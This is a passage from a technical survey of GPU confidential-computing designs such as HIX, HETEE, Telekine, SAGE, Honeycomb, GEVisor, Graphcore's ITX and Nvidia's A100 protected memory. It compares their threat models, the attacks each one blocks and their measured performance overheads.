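3. That virtual address matches the one registered in the TGMR table.
4. The physical address in the entry matches the one registered with it.

If any comparison fails, the processor denies the access. If the operating system maps the GPU's registers into its own address space and tries to send a command, the first comparison fails because the operating system is not the GPU enclave. If it instead changes the driver's page table so that the command buffer's address leads to ordinary memory, where it could read the driver's commands, the fourth comparison fails.

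The walker makes these checks only when a translation is missing from the TLB, so repeated accesses to the same page run at normal speed. The checks happen in the CPU, so HIX adds nothing to address translation inside the GPU.

### Freezing the PCIe route

A packet with the correct physical address can still fail to reach the GPU, because privileged software can rewrite the registers that determine where it goes. Each PCIe device has base address registers that hold the range of addresses it responds to, and the bridges and switches along the path have similar registers.

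In their conference talk, Jang and colleagues illustrated the attack with a GPU that responds to addresses 0x24 to 0x4f and an untrusted device that responds to 0x04 to 0x0f. The attacker swaps the two ranges. When the driver next writes to the GPU's address, the translation passes all four checks, but the packet goes to the untrusted device.

HIX prevents this with a lockdown in the root complex, which begins when the driver calls EGCREATE. Requests to change a device's configuration travel through the root complex as packets that name the device and the register. Once the lockdown begins, the root complex inspects these packets and discards any that would alter the address map or the routing of any device between itself and the GPU.

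An attacker could still set up a false route before the lockdown begins, so HIX includes the routing registers' values in the GPU enclave's measurement, the hash that SGX reports during attestation.

Software normally finds out how much address space a device needs by writing all ones to a base address register and reading back the result. Under the lockdown, the root complex would discard that write, so Jang and colleagues suggest letting this one value through as an exception.

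Once the route is fixed, the GPU enclave checks that the GPU's BIOS (the startup firmware stored on the card) is genuine. It then resets the GPU to remove any program an attacker might have left running.

### One encrypted copy

The GPU enclave sends commands over the protected MMIO path. Copying a large matrix this way would be slow, so HIX can use DMA for bulk data. But SGX blocks DMA access to enclave memory, so the matrix has to pass through ordinary host memory. HIX therefore encrypts it for that part of the transfer.

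To set up encryption, the user enclave and the GPU enclave first attest to each other. The two enclaves and the GPU then agree on a key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each party contributes a secret number. All three derive the same key from the values they exchange, but an observer who records those values cannot derive the key. Each user enclave has its own key.

The user enclave then copies a matrix to the GPU as follows:

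1. It encrypts a description of the request, including the size of the matrix, and notifies the GPU enclave through a message queue.
2. The GPU enclave decrypts the description and accepts the request.
3. The user enclave encrypts the matrix and writes the ciphertext to memory that both processes share. It notifies the GPU enclave again.
4. The GPU enclave commands the GPU to fetch the ciphertext directly from the shared memory into its own memory.
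5. The GPU enclave launches a decryption kernel on the GPU, which checks the data for tampering and decrypts it.
6. The GPU enclave reports that the copy is complete, and the user enclave can send its next request.

Results return the same way in reverse, with an encryption kernel on the GPU. As in Graviton, the encryption exposes altered or replayed data.

The shared key lets the ciphertext go straight from the shared memory to the GPU, so Jang and colleagues call this a single-copy mechanism. If the user enclave had one key with the driver and the driver had another with the GPU, the GPU enclave would have to copy the matrix into its own memory, decrypt it, encrypt it again and send it on. HIX also splits large transfers into chunks, so that the user enclave encrypts one chunk while the previous one is on its way.

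The driver holds every customer's key, so it can decrypt all of their data. It also decides which GPU memory each customer gets. The GPU enclave, where the driver runs, creates a separate GPU context with its own address space for each user enclave, and must clear memory before reusing it. Nothing on the GPU checks that the driver does this correctly.

### An emulated CPU and a real GPU

No processor had the new instructions, so Jang and colleagues emulated them with KVM and QEMU, software that runs virtual machines on Linux. When a program in the virtual machine executed EGCREATE or EGADD, the real processor handed control to KVM, which performed the operation and kept the hidden tables. KVM also performed the address checks, and QEMU's emulated PCIe root port enforced the lockdown.

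The GPU was a real Nvidia GeForce GTX 580 with 1.5 GB of memory. The researchers chose this old card because Gdev, the open-source CUDA software they adapted for the GPU enclave, did not support newer ones. Conveniently, Gdev waits for the GPU by repeatedly reading a register instead of relying on interrupts, which the operating system would have to deliver.

Intel's modified versions of KVM and QEMU made SGX available inside the virtual machine, so the HIX prototype ran its application and driver in enclaves, which Graviton's prototype had not done. But software emulated all the new hardware, so the measurements mostly capture the time spent on encryption and give little indication of how fast or secure the new parts of the CPU would be.

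### Computation against data transfer

Jang and colleagues first compared HIX with unmodified Gdev on two simple programs, matrix addition and matrix multiplication. At the largest size, 11,264 by 11,264, multiplication slowed by 6.34%, from 44.9 to 47.8 seconds. Addition went from 2.1 to 4.9 seconds, which is 2.3 times as long, though the researchers describe it as about 2.5 times slower.

In absolute terms, the two programs slowed by nearly the same amount, 2.8 seconds for addition and 2.9 for multiplication. Both copy 1,452 MB between the CPU and the GPU, so both need the same amount of encryption. Multiplication does far more arithmetic on each number and takes longer to run, so the delay is a smaller share of its total time.

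The published times for both programs, at all four matrix sizes, closely fit a simple rule:

extra time ≈ 2 ms × (megabytes copied) − 85 ms

The first term is mainly encryption and decryption time. The second is the time saved at startup, because tasks initialize faster under HIX than under plain Gdev. This saving is unrelated to security, but it affects the results of the main test.

That test used nine programs from Rodinia, a standard collection of GPU benchmarks.

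| Program | Data copied (MB) | Gdev (ms) | HIX (ms) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 256 | 246 | 626 | +154% |
| Back propagation | 160 | 325 | 590 | +82% |
| Needleman-Wunsch | 192 | 439 | 747 | +70% |
| Breadth-first search | 50 | 209 | 270 | +29% |
| SRAD | 48 | 780 | 952 | +22% |
| Gaussian elimination | 64 | 2,466 | 2,420 | −2% |
| LU decomposition | 32 | 272 | 219 | −19% |
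| K-nearest neighbours | 0.5 | 179 | 97 | −46% |
| Hotspot | 12 | 212 | 108 | −49% |

HIX slowed the programs by 26.8% on average. The three that copy the most data slowed by 154%, 81.5% and 70.1%. Gaussian elimination copies more data than breadth-first search, but it computes for over two seconds, and HIX made almost no difference to its running time.

The rule from the matrix programs predicts the extra time to within about 50 ms for seven of the nine programs. It is off by about 90 ms for Gaussian elimination and 160 ms for SRAD, an image-processing program. The amount of data copied therefore explains most of the extra time, but not all of it.

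The 26.8% average makes HIX's overhead look low because it includes four programs that ran faster under HIX. Two of them took about half as long as they did without HIX, because they were so short that the time saved at startup outweighed the added overhead. The five programs that slowed down took 71% longer on average. For a long job, the time saved at startup would be negligible, and the overhead would depend on how much the job computes per byte copied, as Volos and colleagues also found for Graviton.

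A newer GPU would finish the computation sooner, but the CPU would still take as long to encrypt the data, so transfers would take up a larger share of the total time unless faster encryption made up for it.

Jang and colleagues also ran the benchmarks for several users at once. HIX took 45.2% longer than Gdev with two users and 39.7% longer with four. The GTX 580 can run only one context at a time, and the encryption kernels made it switch between users more often. Small encryption jobs also left much of the GPU idle. The researchers expected Nvidia's Volta generation, which can run separate users' work side by side, to reduce the overhead significantly, but they did not test it.

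### How far HIX suits commodity GPUs

HIX needs no change to the GPU's hardware, but this leaves it unable to resist physical attacks. Packets injected into the PCIe bus bypass the checks in the processor and the root complex, and the GPU accepts any packet it receives. Data in GPU memory is also unencrypted. Graviton's design relies on that memory being inside the GPU package, but HIX is meant to support any existing card, so its design cannot rely on this.

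HIX also gives up direct transfers between GPUs, even when a machine contains several protected ones. This seriously restricts programs that spread their work over many GPUs. Features such as Nvidia's GPUDirect let one device send data to another over PCIe without involving the CPU, but HIX protects only the path between an enclave and a GPU. A hostile operating system might also program another device, such as a network card, to send packets to the GPU. Jang and colleagues do not discuss this attack in their security analysis. Their prototype does not support demand paging either, so a program's data must fit in GPU memory.

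HIX authenticates the GPU less strongly than Graviton, in which a secret key in the chip signs a report, because commodity GPUs of the time had no such key. Wang and colleagues list HIX as having a hardware root of trust on the GPU, but Jang and colleagues describe only the BIOS check and the reset. A remote customer receives a signed report about the GPU enclave and has to rely on that enclave to check the card. The card itself supplies the BIOS for this check, so a card with malicious hardware could supply a clean copy. The GPU also has no key to prove its identity during the Diffie-Hellman exchange, so the driver relies on the locked route alone to ensure that it is exchanging keys with the right device. This fits a threat model that trusts the card, but it gives a customer little protection if the operator has installed a counterfeit.

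In *SAGE* (2022), Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues tried to authenticate a GPU without a device key by measuring how quickly it computed a checksum of its own code.

Moving the driver into an enclave protects it from the operating system, but not from its own bugs. Customers send requests to the same driver, so one who found an exploitable bug could take control of it, including everyone's keys and memory assignments. The risk grows with the amount of code. Wang and colleagues count about 300,000 lines in Gdev and 1.4 million in Nvidia's official kernel driver. *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor* (Wu, Tian and Kim, 2023) adds that outsiders might be unable to move a proprietary driver out of the kernel. A cloud company that wanted HIX for current Nvidia cards would thus have needed Nvidia's help with the software, though not new chips. Nvidia later put the H100's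 driver inside the CPU's TEE too, but in a CVM rather than an enclave.

The larger obstacle was the CPU. HIX needs new instructions, a modified page table walker and a modified root complex. Only Intel could supply these for a design based on SGX, so HIX depended on the CPU's manufacturer instead of the GPU's. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* lists HIX and Graviton among designs that require substantial hardware changes, and Wu and colleagues criticize both as impossible to adopt on existing machines.

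HIX's change to the CPU could serve many devices, whereas Graviton's changes would have to be repeated for every new kind of accelerator. In their talk, Jang and colleagues proposed giving storage drives and other accelerators their own driver enclaves, each with exclusive access to its device. But the design depended on SGX remaining available. By 2022, Ivanov and colleagues were citing SGX's deprecation as an example of how vendors abandon one TEE technology for another, although the Intel server they used in their tests still supported it.

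## 2019 to 2023: Designs for existing GPUs and the side-channel objection

HETEE (Heterogeneous TEE) works with existing GPUs and CPUs, whereas Graviton needed a new GPU and HIX a new CPU. It puts ordinary GPUs in a tamper-resistant box with a small trusted computer, and uses a PCIe switch to disconnect the cloud's servers from any GPU that is doing confidential work. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) described the first version.

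### A trusted box behind a switch

The trusted computer, called the security controller, has its own processor, memory and operating system. It also manages the switch, so it controls which devices each connected computer can see. When it takes a GPU for confidential work, the GPU disappears from the host's address space, so a hostile operating system cannot address it.

A customer first checks a signed report of the controller's firmware and system software and agrees on an encryption key with the controller. She then sends her encrypted program and data through a task queue. The host, which needs no CPU enclave, relays the ciphertext but cannot read it. The controller decrypts each task, runs the program on a GPU and returns encrypted results.

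Zhu and colleagues call the controller the only trusted unit in the system, which slightly understates how much software must be trusted. The controller runs the whole GPU driver, CUDA and machine-learning software such as TensorFlow on a customized Linux, so a bug in any of these could expose a customer's data. The design also assumes that a GPU's firmware will carry out a reset command, whatever program was running on the GPU before.

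That assumption matters because the switch can give a GPU to the host for ordinary work and take it back later, even in the middle of a job. Only one task uses a GPU at a time, and the controller cleans the GPU between tasks. On an Nvidia Titan X, overwriting the 12 GB of main GPU memory took 44 milliseconds and CUDA's reset function took 71 milliseconds, but neither clears everything. Turning off the power clears everything, but a restart takes minutes. The researchers combined overwriting and resetting, which removes most of the known leftover data.

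Inside the box, data crosses the PCIe bus between the controller and the GPU unencrypted, so an intruder with a probe could read it. The proposed physical defences are locks, a wire mesh that detects intrusion, and circuits that destroy themselves when someone breaks in. The researchers list these existing techniques as suitable but report no test of them on HETEE.

The first prototype did not test the isolation either. Its controller was an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, that also had two small ARM processor cores. The researchers found no GPU driver or CUDA version that would run on those cores, so the FPGA decrypted each task and sent it back to the untrusted host, which operated the GPU. An ordinary PCIe bridge stood in for the switch. The prototype was enough to estimate performance, though the extra copying probably made HETEE look slower than it would be.

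Across six image-recognition networks, the prototype processed an average of 12.34% less data per second than an unprotected server when running trained networks (inference) and 9.87% less when training them. AlexNet, a small network, lost 40% of its inference throughput with batches of 16 images, while ResNet50 lost only 1%. A single inference task took 121.4% longer on average, which would matter more to a customer waiting for an answer than to one training a model overnight.

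The researchers put the cost of HETEE's controller, switches and circuit boards at $2,779 for a server with eight GPUs. That is 4% of the roughly $69,600 that eight V100s would have cost at the price they cite.

A year later, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment*, extended the design to a whole rack of servers and shrank its trusted core. They moved the driver and machine-learning software from the controller to separate small servers inside the device. The controller checks each of these servers when a confidential task begins, and hardware separates one customer's small server and GPUs from another's. On ResNet152, this version lost at most 2.17% of throughput in inference and 0.95% in training. Wu and colleagues give 2.17% as HETEE's overhead in a table comparing GPU TEEs, but that figure comes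 from one large network that does a lot of computation on each image. The first version had also lost as little as 1% on ResNet152.

### What encryption leaves visible

In *Isolation and Beyond* (2019), Hunt, Jia and colleagues objected that neither Graviton nor HIX hides the pattern of its communication with the GPU. Encryption hides the contents of a message, but the host still sees its size and when it is sent. If an application sends a batch of data to the GPU and nothing else passes between them until the result comes back, the host knows how long the GPU took. Earlier researchers had recovered AES keys from the running times of encryption programs on GPUs.

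In *Telekine*, published in 2020, Hunt and colleagues showed that a similar leak affects machine learning. In an image-recognition network, the time each layer's GPU kernel takes varies slightly with the input image. The researchers trained a model to guess the kind of image from these times alone. The attacker needs neither the decrypted image nor the victim's training data.

The guesses were right 78% of the time with two kinds of image, 55% with three and 42% with four, where random guessing would give 50%, 33% and 25%. With thirty kinds, accuracy was still more than 1.9 times as good as chance. Processing images in batches did not hide their kind. When all 32 images in a batch were of the same kind, out of four possible kinds, accuracy rose to 65.4% because the larger batch amplified the differences in timing.

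Guessing an image's category reveals much less than recovering the image, and the attacker has to know the possible categories in advance. The experiment used AMD GPUs, and preliminary tests suggested that the same attack was much weaker on Nvidia's. I think the experiment shows that the leak exists, but gives little idea of how serious it would have been on the GPUs that most cloud customers were using.

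The attack also depended on seeing each GPU kernel separately. When the researchers gave their model only the total running time, it did little better than random guessing. HETEE's driver runs inside the box, so the host sees only how long a whole task takes and when encrypted data arrives. HETEE would therefore probably have blocked this attack, although its designers left a thorough analysis of leaks to future work.

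### Traffic on a fixed schedule

Telekine defends against side channels by making the traffic between the customer and the GPU look the same whatever the data. The application and the GPU runtime run on the customer's computer, and the cloud server only passes along encrypted commands. Hunt and colleagues avoided CPU TEEs because those on the market did not protect against side channels.

A library on the customer's computer translates all of the application's GPU requests into commands that either launch a kernel or copy data. It splits or pads the commands so that all those of one kind have the same size, then sends them at fixed times. In most of the tests, it sent 32 launches every 15 milliseconds and copied one megabyte of data in each direction every 30 milliseconds. If the application has nothing to send, the library sends dummy commands.

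A copy normally waits for the preceding GPU kernel to finish, so its timing reveals how long the kernel ran. Telekine puts copies and kernel launches in separate queues and never makes a copy wait. To keep work in order, it adds small GPU kernels that pause the computation until the data it needs has arrived. To collect a result, the library repeatedly copies the output buffer back on schedule until it finds a tag showing that the result is ready. The host can't distinguish the successful copy from the earlier ones.

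All this requires a GPU TEE stricter than Graviton. The GPU must accept dummy launches and take commands from its queue at a steady rate, even when it is busy. It must not signal when a GPU kernel finishes or leak information between customers who share it. It should also disable its performance counters, which earlier attacks had exploited. Nvidia later did this in the H100's confidential mode. No such GPU existed, so the prototype decrypted launch commands on the server's CPU to imitate the decryption delay.

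Over a simulated connection with a 10-millisecond round trip, training three image-recognition networks took 10% to 22% longer than on an unprotected local GPU. Most of the slowdown came from using a distant GPU and encrypting the traffic. For ResNet, they accounted for 15 percentage points of the 19% slowdown, and the fixed schedule added the other 4. Graph algorithms took 18% to 41% longer.

Short jobs slowed down far more. Classifying one image with ResNet took 273 milliseconds instead of 20, because the result had to wait for its place in the schedule. With batches of 64 images over a real connection between Austin and Dallas, the delay was at most 8%. The schedule also used 533 megabits per second of network capacity, even when the application had nothing to send.

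An observer could still tell whether a customer was running machine learning or graph processing, because the two used different schedules. The total running time is also visible unless customers hide it themselves, which slows the work further. Even so, the modest slowdown in training suggests that GPU designers could have done more about timing than exclude it from their threat models.

### Three designs in software

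Ivanov and colleagues built SAGE, a timed check for Nvidia's A100. An SGX enclave on the host sends the GPU a random challenge, and the GPU computes a checksum of the checking program's code. The program occupies the whole GPU, so any instruction an attacker adds should delay the answer. In the main test, one extra instruction raised the running time to 0.4966 seconds, just over the cut-off of 0.4964. If the answer is correct and on time, the enclave and the GPU agree on a key, and the customer's GPU kernel then runs at full speed. But the enclave has to compute the same checksum to check the answer, which took 21.6 seconds on one server's CPU and 102 seconds on another's.

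That version of SAGE has no defence against an attacker who runs altered code while computing the checksum over a clean copy stored elsewhere. Self-modifying code is the remedy, but reloading the modified instructions left the GPU working at 75% of its peak, and an attacker could use the idle time. A variant that filled the idle time needed between 8 and 39 minutes of checking on the CPU, which the researchers considered impractical. SAGE also trusts the GPU driver and runtime, which run outside the enclave, so it cannot resist a compromised driver even though its threat model assumes that the attacker controls the operating system. Attacks on SGX itself, including side channels, are out of scope.

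Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) object in *Honeycomb* that hardware changes "have a long lead time to deploy in production environments". Honeycomb instead inspects each GPU kernel before it runs and accepts it only if it cannot reach memory outside its permitted regions. Suppose a kernel runs 32,768 threads, each writing four bytes at its own place in an array. The validator works out from the machine code that the kernel can write to at most 128 KB from the start of the array. At each launch, it then only has to check that the array starts at least 128 KB before the end of the permitted region. If an address depends on a value the kernel reads from memory, the validator can't predict the address, so the programmer has to add a check to the code.

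Two monitors enforce the rest. One runs inside the customer's confidential virtual machine and launches only GPU kernels that have passed inspection. The other runs beneath the GPU driver and keeps a record of page ownership like Graviton's, so customers do not have to trust the driver. They still have to trust the GPU and its memory, the CPU's TEE (AMD's SEV-SNP in the prototype) and about 83,000 lines of Honeycomb's own code. Side channels are again outside the threat model. Fine-tuning a small language model took no longer than on an unprotected system, and running BERT, another language model, took 2% longer. An image-processing program took 27% longer, partly because Honeycomb's replacement driver was slow at large copies. The prototype's security was incomplete because it did not yet use SEV-SNP to protect the virtual machine containing the GPU driver and its monitor.

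GEVisor, by Wu and colleagues, runs the application and part of the GPU runtime in an SGX enclave and adds a small hypervisor, about 3,800 lines long, beneath the operating system. The hypervisor controls a second layer of page tables, which it uses to give only the enclave access to the host memory and MMIO addresses it uses to communicate with the GPU, and to keep other programs out of the enclave's GPU memory. The driver stays outside the trusted computing base. The researchers proved security properties of the design with one tool and checked most of the code with another, though they had to inspect some loops by hand. GEVisor relies on the CPU, the GPU, their firmware and Intel's mechanism for starting a hypervisor in a known state. To save time, it doesn't encrypt data on its way to the GPU, so it can't resist an attacker with a probe on the bus. Its threat model also excludes side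 channels.

Wu and colleagues report an average overhead of 13.1% for nine neural networks and 18% for the Rodinia benchmarks. Their abstract gives these as overheads relative to native GPU computation, but the baseline in the evaluation is a program already running in an enclave. Calculated from the published running times, the nine networks take about 55% longer on average than with the unprotected GPU software. Most of that slowdown comes from SGX rather than the hypervisor, but both would affect a customer's program.

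### The vendor's part

None of these designs removed the need for vendor support, though HETEE came close. It could use GPUs as sold, and its controller and switch could be built from existing parts. But its designers concluded that cleaning the GPU more thoroughly between customers would require the hardware vendors' help, since software cannot reach everywhere the GPU holds data. A cloud company would also have had to install and guard special boxes.

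The software designs ran into the same lack of access. Ivanov and colleagues found that controlling the exact order of instructions on the A100 was "very difficult without vendor support", and asked for a new instruction to clear the instruction cache. Mai and colleagues found no public specification of how to initialize their AMD card, so they recorded what AMD's driver did, studied its source code and treated the resulting initialization sequence as correct. In doing so, they found five security bugs in the driver, which AMD's developers confirmed.

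Honeycomb also needs a trusted path between the CPU and the GPU. Its prototype used SEV-TIO, AMD's extension of its CPU TEE to devices. A server with tamper detection and a hypervisor that takes control of the bus at startup could provide the path instead. Honeycomb therefore does not require a new GPU, but it may still require new features elsewhere in the machine. GEVisor works with older hardware but does not address physical attacks.

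Proof of the GPU's identity was the hardest thing to replace. HETEE's signed report covers its controller, and GEVisor's covers the enclave and the hypervisor. Honeycomb assumes that the customer knows the server's hardware, down to the slot that holds the GPU. With all three, the customer has to trust that the GPU is genuine. SAGE tests the GPU itself, but it works only if the exact model and clock speed are known and the attacker has no faster GPU in the same machine. A factory-installed key like Graviton's avoids these difficulties, but only the manufacturer can supply one. *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing*, an ETH Zurich proposal for combining devices with and without TEEs, similarly says in its abstract that building TEEs into accelerators is technically easier but was still far from reality on a wide scale.

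## 2020 to 2022: First support in silicon, on the Graphcore GC200 and Nvidia A100

In 2020 the British company Graphcore included hardware for trusted execution in its GC200 processor. Graphcore worked with a Microsoft team that included Kapil Vaswani and Stavros Volos, two of Graviton's three authors. Nvidia instead used new firmware to add a partial confidential mode to its A100 GPU. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, opened a private preview of the A100 mode in March 2022.

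### A chip that follows a fixed plan

The GC200 is an Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU), a kind of chip that Graphcore designed for machine learning. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes the GC200's security hardware, called IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX).

An IPU has 1,472 tiles, each with a core and its own small memory. These on-chip memories total about 900 MB. The tiles alternate between computing on their own data and exchanging data with each other or with the host. A compiler decides in advance what each tile holds and when each transfer happens, so the finished program specifies the whole job. On a GPU, by contrast, the driver and runtime on the host keep submitting commands while the job runs.

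Graviton and HIX each needed a trusted program on the host to issue those commands. An IPU program fetches its own data, so the host only has to keep a buffer filled. Vaswani and colleagues contrast this with GuardNN, an earlier proposal that also tried to do without a trusted CPU. GuardNN still let the host control the order of instructions, so a hostile host could change the result.

The fixed plan also reduces what an attacker can learn from timing. The tiles use no caches or speculative execution, and every access to their memory takes the same time. Hunt and colleagues exploited the timing of a network's separate layers in *Telekine*, but here the host can time only a whole batch of data. The host can still see the size and number of the batches, and someone with the right equipment could measure the chip's power consumption.

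### Trusted mode and the separate root of trust

A write to a configuration register starts the isolated execution mode, called trusted mode. From then on, the host cannot access the IPU's memory or configuration registers. Only two microcontrollers on the circuit board can: the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU), which is the root of trust, and the IPU Control Unit (ICU), which starts up the IPUs.

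The IPU leaves trusted mode only through a reset. Ordinary resets did not clear the tiles' memory, so the designers added a step that wipes the memory and the encryption keys before the host regains access.

A confidential job occupies an entire IPU, so the design doesn't need a page ownership table like Graviton's. Graviton needed one because several customers could share a GPU's memory. Giving each job its own chip also rules out attacks in which one customer observes another's use of shared resources on the same chip. The researchers considered this restriction reasonable because most machine-learning jobs need at least one whole accelerator.

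The CCU is an off-the-shelf microcontroller, the STM32H753 from STMicroelectronics. In Graviton's design the manufacturer burns a secret key into each GPU, but the CCU generates its own secret, which the manufacturer never learns. When the CCU first comes out of reset, its permanent bootloader draws the secret from a hardware random number generator and stores it where no other firmware can read it.

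At each later boot, the bootloader combines the secret with a hash of the next firmware layer to derive a second secret, which it passes to that layer. That layer combines the second secret with a hash of the layer above it to produce the key that signs attestation reports. Altering either layer changes the signing key, and the certificates that accompany the report show the altered firmware's hash. The scheme is a variant of DICE, an industry standard for device identity.

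Legitimate updates also change the signing key. The lower of the two layers has its own key, which the manufacturer certifies and which is used to certify the signing key. The manufacturer's certificate stays valid after an update to the upper layer but not the lower one. So that the manufacturer need not certify every card again, the CCU also derives a key from the secret alone. This key stays the same across updates and signs a certificate for the lower layer's new key, while a separate certificate lists the approved firmware versions. The researchers found that malicious firmware in the lower layer could use the stable key to impersonate another version, though it would first need the manufacturer's signature to run. They designed a stronger boot procedure to prevent this but did not implement it.

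In Vaswani and colleagues' threat model, an attacker may control everything that happens after the chip's design goes to the manufacturer, including the loading of firmware. To detect a substituted CCU, they plan for a production version in which the IPU's maker would put a secret into the bootloader for each batch and later challenge the assembled board to prove that it holds the secret.

### Encrypting the traffic over PCIe

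Four encryption engines sit between the IPU's PCIe interface and its tiles, two for each direction. Each engine can encrypt or decrypt 16 GB/s with AES-GCM, the cipher that Graviton also used. The engine speeds add up to 32 GB/s each way and 64 GB/s in total, but the paper gives the combined rate as 32 GB/s "bidirectional", which could mean the total for both directions.

At its rated speed, one of these engines would process 64 MB in about 4 milliseconds, whereas Graviton's software took 177 milliseconds to perform a secure copy of that size.

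Data travels in frames of at most 1 KB. Each frame consists of a 16-byte identifier, the encrypted contents and a 16-byte authentication tag, so the identifier and tag take up at least 3% of the traffic. An engine uses the tag to check that nobody has altered the frame, but a hostile host could still deliver a genuine frame at the wrong moment, for example by supplying the same training images twice and leaving others out.

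The compiler therefore gives every frame a unique identifier that encodes its stream and its position in that stream. When a tile requests a frame, code on the tile compares the received identifier with the expected one. If they differ, the tile raises an exception and the CCU can end the job. The identifiers must also be unique because AES-GCM loses its security if two frames share both a key and an identifier.

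### Training without a CPU TEE

Several organizations can train a model together on an IPU without trusting the server's CPU or trusting one another with their data:

1. The model's developer compiles the job on a trusted machine. The compiler produces the program and a manifest, which includes the program's hash and a schedule for loading keys. The developer encrypts the program and the model's starting weights, and each data provider encrypts its own data under its own key.
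2. They upload the encrypted files to the cloud server, whose software asks the CCU to create a TEE. The CCU waits for any transfers in progress to finish, switches the IPU to trusted mode, wipes the tiles' memory and hashes the configuration registers.
3. The CCU signs an attestation report that covers the registers, the manifest, the parties' certificates and a fresh public key of its own.
4. Each party checks the report. If it is satisfied, it uses the CCU's public key to encrypt its data key and sends the result through the host. The parties can then go offline.
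5. The CCU loads the keys into the encryption engines and puts a small loader on every tile. Each loader fetches its tile's part of the program.
6. The IPU trains the model and writes it to host memory, encrypted under a key that only the recipients named in advance can obtain.

The host's software relays files and messages throughout but never holds a key. If it loads the wrong keys or withholds data, the job fails without revealing anything.

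The parties still have to trust the compiler and the machine-learning software to translate the training script correctly. They can check this by reviewing the script, compiling it separately and confirming that they all get the same program. This check suits a planned training job better than a public service that answers many users' questions. Each engine holds only 16 keys, so for a large and changing group of users the researchers suggest adding a server inside a CPU TEE to collect requests and re-encrypt them under a few shared keys.

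### Half a minute of overhead

ITX takes up less than 1% of the chip and required no changes to its cores or memory. TSMC made the chip in 2020. Vaswani and colleagues show a development board with two IPUs, dated May 2020, and say it was first evaluated that year.

In the published tests, the researchers trained three image-recognition networks on Cifar-10, the set of small images that Volos and colleagues used for Graviton. The tests used one IPU running at 900 MHz, although Vaswani and colleagues say in their conference slides that the chip can run at 1,400 MHz. For comparison, the researchers trained the same networks in a 48-core confidential virtual machine (CVM) on an AMD server processor.

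| Network | IPU without protection (s) | IPU with ITX (s) | Extra time | Speed relative to the CVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 58 | 92 | 34 s (58%) | 14 times |
| ResNet-56 | 181 | 207 | 26 s (14%) | 17 times |
| ResNet-110 | 1,089 | 1,123 | 34 s (3%) | 13 times |

Vaswani and colleagues report the times for ResNet-110, and the times for the smaller networks can be calculated from the images processed per second. In the abstract, they give an overhead of less than 5% and a speed of up to 17 times that of the CPU system. Only the largest network had an overhead below 5%, and the 17-fold figure comes from a different network.

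The percentages vary so much because ITX added roughly half a minute to every job, regardless of its length. The researchers attributed 40% of the overhead to creating and attesting the TEE, 43% to launching it, 13% to shutting it down and only 4% to encryption during training. Half a minute is negligible in a job that runs for days, so "under 5%" is a fair estimate for large training runs of this kind.

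These networks put little load on the encryption engines, though. A Cifar-10 image is about 3 KB, and the IPU processed 2,849 per second when training ResNet-110, or about 9 MB/s. This is a tiny fraction of what the engines can handle, so the tests give little information about jobs that constantly move large amounts of data between the host and the chip.

The comparison with the CVM mostly measures the advantage of an accelerator over a CPU. The IPU was already 12 to 20 times as fast with all protection switched off. ITX added confidentiality while letting customers keep most of that advantage, as the researchers intended.

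### What the GC200 prototype left exposed

Because the root of trust was a separate chip, encryption keys had to cross the circuit board from the CCU through the ICU to the IPU. An attacker who tapped those connections could read the keys and decrypt the customer's data. They could also alter the record of the ICU's firmware on its way to the CCU, hiding modified firmware from the attestation report. The links between IPUs were also unencrypted.

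These attacks require physical access to the board. The researchers proposed moving the root of trust onto the IPU and adding encryption engines to the links in a later generation. For the existing chip, they had to treat the ICU and the links as trusted, although their threat model otherwise allows an attacker physical access to the machine.

The software was also incomplete. It supported only one IPU and could not securely resume an interrupted job. The prototype omitted the check that prevents a host from substituting different code or a different key. In the full design, the loaders hash the program after decrypting it, and the CCU compares the result with the hash in the manifest. The prototype did have encryption and a trusted mode in real hardware, which neither Graviton nor HIX had.

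Vaswani and colleagues write that "significant work remains to turn our work into production". They describe ITX as experimental and the board as non-production.

### From protected films to protected data

Nvidia's route to trusted execution on the A100 began with protecting films from piracy. Studios did not want viewers to copy the decrypted pictures, so Nvidia's GPUs kept them in a part of GPU memory called the video protected region. If an engine read from this region and then tried to write outside it, the hardware raised a fault. Only a secured display engine could take pictures out of the region, and it could send them only to a screen.

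This protection already guarded against the person operating the computer. When confidential computing emerged, a few people at Nvidia asked whether a similar region could hold a customer's data. They found that Ampere GPUs, including the A100, had the building blocks for a partial version. New firmware could set up an enclave in GPU memory, which Nvidia called Ampere Protected Memory (APM).

A film leaves the GPU as a picture on a screen, but the result of a computation has to return to the customer through the untrusted host. APM therefore replaced the display engine with SEC2, a security microcontroller on the GPU. Only SEC2 could read from the enclave and write outside it, and it encrypted the data before writing. Any other engine that tried to write outside faulted. Otherwise, a hostile driver could have used an ordinary copy engine to copy the customer's matrix into host memory unencrypted.

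Microsoft's *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud* (2022) explains how the GPU driver and SEC2 agree on a key. The driver, running in a TEE on the CPU, first checks whether the GPU is in confidential mode. It then requests an attestation report from SEC2 and verifies that the GPU is genuine and has approved firmware. Next, the driver and SEC2 use SPDM, a standard protocol by which a host authenticates a device and agrees on encryption keys with it. They perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange, as the enclaves and the GPU do in HIX, to establish a fresh session key.

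To send a matrix to the GPU, the driver encrypts it with the session key and places it in a bounce buffer in host memory. SEC2 decrypts the matrix and copies it into the protected region, where GPU kernels can use it as ordinary data. The GPU's memory is unencrypted, as in Graviton. All protected transfers must pass through SEC2, which may have limited their speed, but Microsoft gives no measurements.

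### Secret data, exposed code

APM kept data confidential but not code, and it protected the integrity of neither. The video protected region was designed to stop pictures from leaving, which is all a studio needs, but a cloud customer also needs to know that nobody has changed the computation.

Suppose a customer asks the GPU to multiply two matrices. The host cannot read them, because they arrive encrypted and only SEC2 can take data out of the enclave. But if the host can alter the launch command or the GPU kernel's code, it can make the GPU add the matrices instead. SEC2 then encrypts the wrong answer and sends it back. Because the encryption is intact, the customer's software has no sign that anything went wrong.

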